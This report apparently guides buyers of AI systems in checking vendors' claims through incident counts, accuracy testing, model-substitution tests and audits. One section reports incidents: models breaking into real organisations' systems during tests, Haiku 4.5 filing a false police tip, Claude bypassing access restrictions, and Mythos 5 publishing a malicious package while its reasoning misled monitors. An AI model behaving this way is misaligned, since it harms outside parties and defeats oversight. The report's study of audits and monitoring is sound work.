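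The estimate can be too low even if neither list copies the other, because some failures attract more attention. If 20 of the 50 failures are dramatic and each list includes 80% of them, but only 10% of the 30 dull ones, each list will contain about 19 failures, and about 13 will appear in both. The formula then gives about 28 instead of 50, because it mostly counts the dramatic failures.

Poor matching has the opposite effect. If the reviewer recognises only four of the six shared failures, the estimate rises from 50 to 75. A reviewer can easily miss matches between AI incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports that the OECD's incident monitor can split one event into several entries when news coverage continues over months, and that it defines an incident slightly differently from the AI Incident Database.

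A third list helps because a reviewer can't tell from two lists whether they depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that use French health records, strongly recommends at least three sources. For a buyer with only two lists, the estimate is best treated as a rough minimum, provided the matching was careful.

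Researchers have begun to apply the method to AI systems. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses overlapping, incomplete logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from every log. Its data are all synthetic, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a company's real logs.

The calculation doesn't identify the missing failures, but the buyer can still use the number to question the vendor. A city that knows of 29 failures and suspects there were about 50 can ask how many the vendor has on record. If the vendor answers "12", its records are poor or its answer is wrong, and the city can start by asking about the at least 17 known failures that the vendor didn't count.

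### How well language models do this work

Comparing a 200-page system card with a checklist, an older version and three competitors' reports could take a person several days. Language models do it much faster, and projects that have tried this give some idea of the mistakes the models make.

The *AI Transparency Atlas* automated almost the whole process. For each subject in its framework, such as jailbreaks, its software generated search queries and collected passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and other public sources. Three language models then labelled the information as detailed, mentioned or absent, and a majority vote determined the final label. Reviewing 50 models cost less than $3.

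Majority voting works well against random mistakes. If each of three language models were wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But all three read the same search results, so if the search misses the page with the jailbreak results, all three will probably write "absent". Two incident lists can miss the same event for a similar reason. The Atlas doesn't report how often its labels agreed with human scorers, so there is less evidence for its accuracy than for its low cost.

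Wan and colleagues compared an AI agent, built on Claude 4, with human researchers for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The agent found more information than the researchers for five of the six companies that had sent no report, and tied with them on the sixth, Alibaba. But it was much better at some subjects than others.

For training data, computing power and other inputs, the researchers found more than the agent on as many as eight indicators per company, and the agent found more on at most one. For how companies distribute and monitor their models, the agent found more on three to 14 indicators. Wan and colleagues think this is because facts about training are usually deep inside a few technical documents, while facts about use are scattered across many web pages. A reviewer with limited time could therefore read the system card and have the agent search everything else.

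The researchers mainly overlooked information, while the agent both overlooked information and returned passages that seemed relevant but didn't answer the question. Often only an expert could recognise these passages, so the agent saved time on searching but not on judging what it found. More capable models have appeared since, so a current agent may do better.

Staufer and colleagues used a language model after people had filled in the AI Agent Index's 1,350 fields and a second person had reviewed each entry. The reviewers resolved differences in 37 fields through discussion. GPT-5.2 then searched the web for each entry and proposed a corrected version with sources and a confidence rating. A person checked every result and source before changing anything. The researchers gave the model the existing entry along with the question, which may have encouraged it to agree. A reviewer who wants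 an independent second opinion can withhold the first answer from the model.

The hardest language model output to check is a claim that something is missing. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that a system card contains an error rate by asking the model for the sentence and finding it in the card, but has to read the card to be sure that it contains none. Chincholikar and Chawla's check on their own searches offers a practical compromise, which is to read in full a random sample of the documents with "absent" results. Before accusing a vendor of leaving out a material fact, though, a reviewer should read the whole document and then ask the vendor where the information is.

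## What can testing the system reveal that its documents do not?

Comparing documents reveals only facts that somebody has written down. If nobody has published how often the transcription software gets a street address wrong on emergency calls, the city can run the software on its own recordings and count the errors. This is black-box testing, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs. It requires little from the vendor beyond a working account, and it works even if the vendor never measured the error rate.

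### Checking a vendor's figure on the buyer's own cases

Suppose the vendor claims that its software gets the address right on 90% of calls. The city draws 200 recordings at random from the past year's calls in which someone gave an address. If staff chose the recordings by hand, they would probably pick clear ones, or memorable ones where something went wrong. The vendor shouldn't choose them either, or receive them early enough to adjust the software to them.

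Before running the software, the city should write down what counts as correct. The rule has to cover a correct street with a wrong house number, an address the software leaves blank, and harmless differences such as "St" for "Street". Otherwise, people who like the product can settle every doubtful case in its favour.

Next, two people listen to each recording and write down the address without seeing the software's version, because someone who has just read "Oakwood" is more likely to hear "Oakwood". A third person settles any disagreements.

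The software gets 164 of the 200 addresses right, or 82%. A different random sample would have given a slightly different result, so the city needs a range. The quick formula for a 95% interval is

0.82 ± 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200) = 0.82 ± 0.053

Wilson's method, which is slightly more accurate, gives a range of about 76% to 87%, which excludes the vendor's 90%. If the software got 90% of the city's addresses right, fewer than one sample in 1,000 would contain 164 or fewer correct answers.

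The claim therefore doesn't hold for this buyer. The vendor may have measured 90% honestly on clearer recordings, and the city can now ask which recordings it used. The result also depends on the scoring rule. If 12 of the 36 errors were doubtful cases and the city decided afterwards to count them as correct, the result would be 88%, with an interval of about 83% to 92%, and the test would no longer contradict the vendor's claim.

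The 200 calls might contain 20,000 words, but the city shouldn't treat those as 20,000 separate tests. Words from one call share a caller, a phone line and background noise, so the software tends to get many of them wrong together. An interval calculated as if the words were independent would be far too narrow.

Results for a single dialect need a larger sample. If speakers of one dialect make a tenth of the calls, a random sample of 200 will include only about 20 from them. If the software gets 15 of those 20 right, the rate is 75%, but the interval runs from 53% to 89%, which is too wide to support a conclusion. The city could instead draw 100 calls from that dialect and 200 from everyone else. If the software gets 75 of the 100 and 166 of the 200 right, the dialect's interval narrows to about 66% to 82%. To get the overall rate, the city must weight each group by its real share of calls,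 which gives 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 83% = 82.2%. Pooling the 300 calls would give 80.3%, because the sample contains too many speakers of the dialect.

Sampling is much weaker for rare failures. Suppose the city runs 300 test calls and the software never drops an entire transcript. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the city can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower ones. A line that takes 500 calls a day could still lose five transcripts daily. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the city would need about 3,000 calls without a failure.

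### The sepsis alert that hospitals checked

A hospital that ran such a check in 2021 got a much worse result than the vendor, Epic Systems, had reported. Epic sold a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors often struggle to recognise it early. At the time, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's software.

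*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The study found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic's information sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

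The model issued alerts for 18% of the hospital stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 that involved sepsis, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. A patient flagged by an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight such patients to find one case.

Most of the disagreement came from how each side defined a case. Epic counted patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis, and it dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored alerts that arrived after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. A buyer who asked how Epic defined sepsis and its onset could have seen the problem without running a test.

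Epic released a new version in 2022 and adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis. It told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had begun work in February 2021, four months before the study appeared. The study therefore can't have prompted Epic to start, though it may have influenced the later work.

Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the first version with AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. A result from one hospital, good or bad, is therefore a poor substitute for testing the system at another.

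*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. This time the results supported the vendor's figure. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the four systems found 0.82 to 0.92. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site.

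| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded because the model had no reliable score in time | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A sepsis model with a good AUC can still produce mostly false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. Of every 1,000 eligible visits at Michigan, 41 involved sepsis. A threshold that catches 60% of cases would flag about 25 of those visits, along with 17% of the other 959, or 163. Only 25 of the 188 flagged visits, or 13%, would involve sepsis. A hospital needs that percentage to decide how many nurses to assign to the alerts, and can't calculate it from the AUC alone.

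The thresholds differ so much that a hospital can't safely copy another's setting. The unit of scoring also changes the result. At Emory, the model's AUC was 0.90 when the researchers scored each visit once, but 0.76 when they scored every prediction the model made during a visit.

The test has limits. All four health systems had tuned the model on their own past patients, so the results don't cover a hospital that installs it untuned. The model was also already in use, so an alert might have led a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. A city can avoid this problem by testing transcription software on recordings made before it installed the software.

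### Testing which model answers

A test on the buyer's own cases measures whatever system answers that day. The buyer may also want to know whether it is the system the documents describe, because companies that host models for others can save money by serving a compressed copy or sending some requests to a cheaper model.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a way to compare a hosted service with the genuine model. The tester runs the genuine model and collects several answers to each prompt, then does the same with the hosted service. Several are needed because a language model's answers to the same prompt vary. The test counts the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same character or word fragment. If answers from the same system match noticeably better than answers from different systems, the two systems probably differ.

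With about ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of simulated trials. It always detected swaps between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between closely related ones, such as two generations of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 hosted copies of Llama models from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights. Checking a copy on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. Compression or a faulty setting can also cause a difference, so a difference doesn't prove that a company swapped the model. But at the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed any change that would alter the answers. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its copies passed. The paper discloses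 this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

Honest services also differ from one another. They choose how much randomness to allow, penalise repetition or add hidden instructions, usually without documenting it. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that tolerates these choices. It calculates how surprising each answer is to the claimed model, compared with what that model would normally write:

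z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The test then finds the one randomness setting that best fits the whole batch, which accounts for most differences an honest service would show, and counts the answers whose z is still above 3. If z followed a normal distribution, only about one in four batches of 200 genuine answers would contain any such answers. Honest services produce them more often than that, so the test raises an alarm only when the count exceeds a threshold of five to eight, depending on the model and the kind of request.

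Mei and colleagues evaluated the test on 26 services they had judged honest and on simulated services that cheated by replacing 10% of answers. Earlier tests, adapted to allow for the same variation among honest services, detected none of this cheating in the main comparisons.

| Test | What the tester needs | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer comparison (Gao and colleagues) | Answers from the genuine model | 5% by design | 23% at the median, for compressed or watermarked models |
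| API-TAIL, with 10% of 200 answers replaced | The claimed model's weights | At most 6.9% | At most 31% in 13 of 16 settings, 58% and 67% in two, and all in one |

API-TAIL had the most trouble detecting the previous release of the same model. When that release came from the developer's own platform and gave long answers, the test never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. But in 79% to 99% of audits, it flagged a service that openly adds its own instructions. A vendor's finished product nearly always adds instructions, so these tests suit a company that buys direct access to a model better than a city that buys a chatbot.

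API-TAIL also can't test closed models such as GPT or Claude, because their weights aren't public. For those, a tester can compare a reseller's service with the developer's official one, or use fingerprinting, which means sending chosen questions and matching the answers against a library of known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers.

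Eleven of the 24 failed the fingerprint test. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most closely resembled a small open model, GLM-4-9B. These resellers work around the developers' regional restrictions and don't document where their access comes from, so the failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary vendors. On a small set of services whose true models the researchers knew, fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% and missed 5%, while answer comparison wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

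Even a 3% false-alarm rate matters when cheating is rare. If 50 of 1,000 services substitute a model, fingerprinting will catch about 48 of them and also flag about 29 of the 950 that don't. More than a third of the flags would be false alarms, so a failed test is a reason to question the vendor before accusing it.

A model can match the expected fingerprint and still perform badly. All three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right fingerprint, one of them loosely, but scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 83.8% through Google. A different model can also score well enough on one test to go unnoticed. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model that scores within two points of GPT-4o-mini on a set of hard science questions. A buyer who ran only those questions would not have noticed the difference, but on competition mathematics Qwen2.5-7B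 scores 3.3%, compared with 14.4% for GPT-4o-mini.

A dishonest host could also spot unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, according to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). Testers should therefore send ordinary-looking requests from an ordinary account, provided the terms of service allow testing. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues discuss secure hardware that can prove which model is running. This is a stronger solution, but the host has to install the hardware.

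### How outsiders found undisclosed base models in 2026

In several recent cases, a stray label or a matching specification revealed the model behind a product, without any statistics.

In March 2026 the coding-software company Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. VentureBeat reported that within hours a developer known as Fynn had routed the product's traffic through a program on his own computer and found the model's identifier in plain text. Cursor then confirmed that it had used Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a vice-president said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to build Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest.

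*中国模型，全球底座* ("Chinese models, global foundation"), published by the Chinese outlet 字母榜 in 2026, describes two similar cases. The Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 in March as a high-performance Japanese model. Within hours, developers saw that its configuration file listed the model type as "deepseek_v3". Rakuten had also removed DeepSeek's licence file, and it added a notice crediting DeepSeek only after people complained. In September, the Saudi company HUMAIN announced a "100% Saudi Model" called HUMAIN M3. Readers noticed that it had exactly as many parameters as MiniMax M3, a Chinese model released shortly before. The man who had announced HUMAIN M3 then acknowledged that HUMAIN had built on MiniMax's model.

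Building on an open model is common and often sensible. The model's origin would still matter to an agency with rules about foreign suppliers and to anyone looking for the right system card, though it may not matter to a programmer who cares only about code quality.

A buyer can easily copy these methods by reading the configuration and licence files of any model it downloads and comparing the published parameter counts with those of well-known open models. The methods work less well on a product that runs entirely on the vendor's servers. The city's computer sends requests to the vendor, which passes them to the model, so the city may never see the model's name.

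### Testing for train-test overlap

Developers rarely report train-test overlap, so outsiders have tried to detect it from a model's behaviour. The simplest method is to write new questions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes a study that tested models on competition problems published after their training data ended. If a model does much worse on the new problems than on equally hard old ones, its training data may have included the old ones.

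Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 old questions right and 160 of 200 new ones. The difference is ten percentage points, with a 95% interval of about three to 17, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new questions might be harder. A tester can check by giving both sets to people, or to an older model whose training ended before either set appeared. If their scores also fall by ten points, the drop is not evidence that the old questions overlap with the model's training data.

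Testers can also change the names, numbers or phrasing of an old question without changing its difficulty. A model that has memorised the original may then fail. But training data can include altered copies too. *Beyond the Black Box* cites experiments in which training on altered test questions raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same field. A model trained on such copies could do well on the reworded test because of overlap with its training data.

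More direct methods check whether the model has memorized the benchmark. A tester can show the model half a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. However, *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), which examines errors in such tests, cites research by Liu and colleagues on models that complete text exactly without explicit training on it. Other methods measure the probability the model assigns to each word of the benchmark, on the theory that text seen in training gets higher probabilities. Many commercial services don't reveal those probabilities. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) adds that in modern models the scores for seen and unseen text can be hard to tell apart, and that small changes in wording can change the result. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant can also erase the signal.

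*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested detection methods under realistic conditions, on ordinary-sized benchmarks and models that had been through this later training. The methods solved 201 of 335 detection problems (60%), and the paper concludes that they can't yet certify that a benchmark is clean. A vendor's statement that an outside test "found no contamination" is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

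An AI agent with web access can also look up a benchmark's questions and answers during the test, which *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) calls search-time contamination. Writing new questions prevents this only until someone posts the answers, so the tester has to switch off web access or keep the answers off the web.

A private sample makes the question of overlap less urgent for most buyers. The city's recordings have never been on the internet, so the software is unlikely to have been trained on them, and the 82% result holds even if overlap inflated the vendor's benchmark scores. The city should hold some recordings back for later tests, because this advantage disappears if the vendor keeps the recordings from a pilot and trains on them.

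### What inputs and outputs can't show

Black-box testing reveals little about where training data came from. If a model recites a newspaper article, it has probably seen the text, but the output doesn't show whether the developer licensed the article or copied it from a website. Model weights can preserve other evidence. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) found numerical traces of restricted Nvidia chips in the published weights of six Chinese models. The analysis required access to the weights, and it supports but doesn't prove the inference that the developers trained the models on those chips.

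Testing on a random sample of past cases also reveals little about conditions missing from the sample. If the city had no major flood last year, its 200 recordings won't include dozens of people shouting over wind and water at once. The city can add such cases, using old recordings or actors, but should report those results separately because they would distort the average.

Test results can also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reseller that passes today could change its model tomorrow. The city can rerun the same recordings every month and after each announced update, and check which answers changed. Suppose the score falls from 164 to 150 because the software now gets 20 addresses wrong that it used to get right, and six right that it used to get wrong. If these changes were random, they should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to six would occur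 only about 1% of the time. Reusing the same recordings makes the test more sensitive than drawing a new sample each month, because differences between calls don't affect the comparison. But the city should also add some new recordings, in case the vendor has adjusted the software to the old set.

Testing can't uncover an evaluation that the vendor ran and never reported. If the software failed a trial in another city last spring, this city won't discover that by playing recordings to it. The city may find the same weakness, but it won't learn that the vendor already knew, how bad the earlier results were, or whether anyone tried to fix the problem. Those facts are in the vendor's records and known to the people who ran the trial.

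## What can an auditor with inside access establish?

An auditor who can read the transcription vendor's files and question its staff can discover a failed trial in another city and establish what the vendor knew when it answered the questionnaire. A small vendor might allow this access for an important customer if the contract requires it. A city can't expect the same access from OpenAI or Google, so it has to rely on auditors who report to many readers.

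### What each kind of access can expose

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies access by what the auditor can see. It borrows three terms from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" for information about how a company built, tested and deployed its system.

| Access | What the auditor can see | Omission it can expose | What stays hidden |
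|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs only | A weakness that the documents don't mention | Whether the company knew about it |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Possible train-test overlap | Where the training data came from |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights | An ability that the model normally refuses to show | Which tests the company ran |
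| Outside-the-box | Internal records, data, code and evaluation results | A withheld result or a failed trial | Anything that nobody recorded or remembers |

White-box access covers only the model, and the weights contain no record of the tests that the company ran on it. To learn about a failed trial that the company left out of its documentation, an auditor needs access to the company's files and staff.

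Access to the model still reveals things that records might not. If words are missing from a transcript, an auditor who can run the speech model and the filter separately can tell whether the model missed them or the filter deleted them afterwards, which a black-box tester can't do. With white-box access, an auditor can also retrain a model slightly and see whether it then answers dangerous questions it used to refuse. This can test a system card's claim that the model lacks the knowledge.

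*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any useful audit needs at least *black-box* testing, because the results show how the system really behaves, and that such testing avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The city should therefore still test the system on its own 200 recordings, even if an auditor has read every file at the vendor's office.

Casper and colleagues point out that even a model card counts as a limited form of "outside-the-box access", so an audit report that says the auditor "reviewed internal documentation" should list the documents.

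*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The paper recommends level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole.

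An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. Auditors today can find much that a company overlooked or preferred not to mention, but they can't guarantee that they'll catch a company that tries to deceive them.

### From the list of tests to a signed statement

The auditor should first ask for a register of every evaluation the company has run on the product, with the date, version, test data and result of each. Suppose the transcription vendor's register lists 14 accuracy tests, and the city received the results of three. Of the other 11, five covered old versions and four were quick checks on ten recordings each. One measured errors by dialect, and one was the failed trial. The city can probably ignore the first nine, but either of the last two could have changed its decision.

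The company writes the register, so it may be incomplete. Someone may have removed a test, or nobody may have thought that a customer's pilot counted as one. To check for completeness, the auditor needs records that the company keeps for other reasons, such as computing bills, job schedules and invoices for test recordings, and should look for each job in the register.

An auditor needs only a small sample of job records to discover a habit of leaving tests out. If 5% of test jobs are missing from the register, the chance that a random sample of 60 jobs includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The sample won't include a test that left no trace in the job records, for example because a customer ran it on its own computers.

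Next, the auditor should draw a sample of raw logs, which record what the software produced for each recording, and recalculate the published figures. The vendor may have discarded 60 of 500 recordings as "unusable" before calculating the error rate, and the auditor may find that most of the 60 were shouted calls from a roadside. Logs can also be incomplete because companies routinely delete old ones, so the auditor should ask for the deletion rules before asking for the logs. If the vendor normally keeps logs for two years, it should explain why any are missing from the weeks of the failed trial.

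Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down. The auditor, not the company, should choose whom to interview, and should see each person without a manager or company lawyer in the room. The auditor can ask everyone the same question, such as "Which test result would a customer most want to know about?" If three engineers mention the trial in the other city and the manager who filled in the questionnaire doesn't, the auditor can then ask the manager about it.

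Employees may stay silent because they fear for their jobs or think a confidentiality agreement binds them, so the company should release them from it in writing. They may also misremember, so an auditor who hears about a trial should look for the records before reporting it as fact.

Last, a senior officer should sign a statement that the company has given the auditor every material result. Financial auditors collect a similar letter from a company's managers, in addition to running their own tests. A false statement is legally riskier than silence, so the officer has a personal reason to ask the engineers whether anything is missing before signing.

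The officer can still sign in good faith and be wrong. "To the best of my knowledge, nothing is missing" gives little assurance if the officer never looked for omissions. A better statement would specify which records the company searched, what dates they cover and who searched them.

### What Anthropic didn't know about its own tests

In 2026 Anthropic discovered several serious incidents in its own records, some of them months old. On 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic started checking its own test runs two days later, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

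A review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they have to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which supplied the test environments, knew about it. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

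That search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while assembling files for the evaluator METR. They recorded a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August | By 9 September |
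| Three models broke into three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 27 July, but it hadn't reached one of the three by 30 July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

The false tip was a different kind of failure. Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

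Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, such as Claude working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says their real-world effects were minimal.

A register of tests would not have exposed the break-ins by itself. Anthropic knew it had run the exercises and had kept the transcripts, but nobody had examined the relevant ones closely enough. An officer who signed a statement in June that no Claude model had broken into a real company during testing would have been sincere but wrong. The accurate answer would have been "not known", but Anthropic had no reason to suspect a break-in.

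A modest sample of logs would probably have missed them as well. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 4% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 55,000. Searching every log for a warning sign is far more practical. In its wider review, Anthropic checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that this check flagged. The search found the four known break-ins again and no others as serious.

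The value of such a search depends on what it looks for. Anthropic published the result on 9 September and discovered the false police tip 19 days later. The September report ruled out only cases of similar or greater severity, so the discovery doesn't contradict it, but a hurried reader of the report could have concluded that nothing else had gone wrong.

Models can also be poor judges of other models' logs. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later ran new monitors on the transcripts, the ones that read the model's reasoning caught the other incidents but missed this one because they accepted that reasoning as true. An auditor who uses a language model to read logs should have it check the actions separately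 from the explanations.

An auditor with inside access can also test a company's account of what went wrong. In July Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had been misled about their surroundings. It then reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, which an outsider with only the July report couldn't have done. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and behaved recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

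Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that when the company looked more widely, it also found various misconfigurations in its recent internal evaluations that models had used, though none led to a break-in outside the test environment.

Outsiders have also found problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own capture-the-flag test of Mythos 5, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. Rein and Kaufman found previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, which they describe in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026).

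None of this makes Anthropic's record worse than that of a developer that never searched its logs and so has no incidents to report.

### What audit reports leave out

An audit report can be as selective as the documents it checks. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication, and that developers usually grant inside access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

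*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record to accompany each evaluation. It would cover who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The auditors would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limits.

To see how much of this was already public, the researchers scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025. For each subject, a report got 0 for leaving it out, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered and 1.15 for its methods, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the auditors were selected and paid. Seventeen of the 20 reports left out that last subject.

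Most of the 20 reports were by developers on their own models, so readers could guess who paid. But seven came from METR, AISI and Apollo Research, which evaluate other organisations' models, and all seven also scored 0 on selection and payment. The scores measure only what the reports include, so a careful audit would still score badly if its report gave few details.

A finding of "no material omissions" is reassuring after three months with the full logs, but much less so after two days with files that the company picked. The company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, but if it could also delete findings, it could leave information out of the published report just as it can in its own documentation. Readers also need to know what the company refused to show, because otherwise they will assume that the auditor saw everything relevant.

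The audit of the transcription vendor could cover these points in one paragraph:

> We spent 15 working days on this audit in May. We asked for the test register, the raw logs, the training data contracts and interviews with six people. The vendor refused to show us the contracts and made four of the six people available. It read our draft, corrected two factual errors and removed one paragraph as a trade secret. That paragraph did not affect our conclusions. The vendor chose us and paid a fixed fee in advance.

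Some reports already include parts of this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that its assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. It also states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is more useful than an unexplained redaction because someone outside the companies had read the missing text. Still, an auditor that hopes to be invited back has some reason to be lenient about redactions.

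The terms of METR's investigation at Anthropic are examples of terms worth publishing. Anthropic says that METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as METR considers necessary, but it could refuse an extension.

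Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. For the transcription software, a new speech model would be an obvious reason for the report to expire.

### What a security certificate covers

Vendors sometimes answer a question about testing by sending a security certificate, which sellers of workplace agents often publish. One of the best known in the United States is SOC 2, though it is strictly an accounting firm's report on a company's controls rather than a certificate. The accountants check, for example, whether the company removes former employees' access to customer data.

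Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the company decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the integrity of its data processing. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date, and for a Type 2 report, also whether they worked over a period, often between three months and a year. The company's managers write the description of the system under examination, and they may exclude the controls of outside suppliers, which for an AI product could include the developer that runs the underlying model.

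SOC 2 does not require the accountants to measure a word error rate. A vendor could have a clean report even if its software gets almost one word in four wrong for speakers of one dialect. The report is good evidence about passwords and backups, and the city should accept it for those questions. The city should ask for the full report instead of a badge on a website, then check that the report names the system on offer and that its dates are recent. It should also check which suppliers and criteria are missing. A Type 2 report also lists the tests that the controls failed.

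### Companies' objections to inside access

Companies reasonably worry that an auditor could leak their methods to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board, executives and in some cases a regulator would get the full report, and everyone else would get a summary. Companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, potential acquirers and the specialists they hire to attack their networks.

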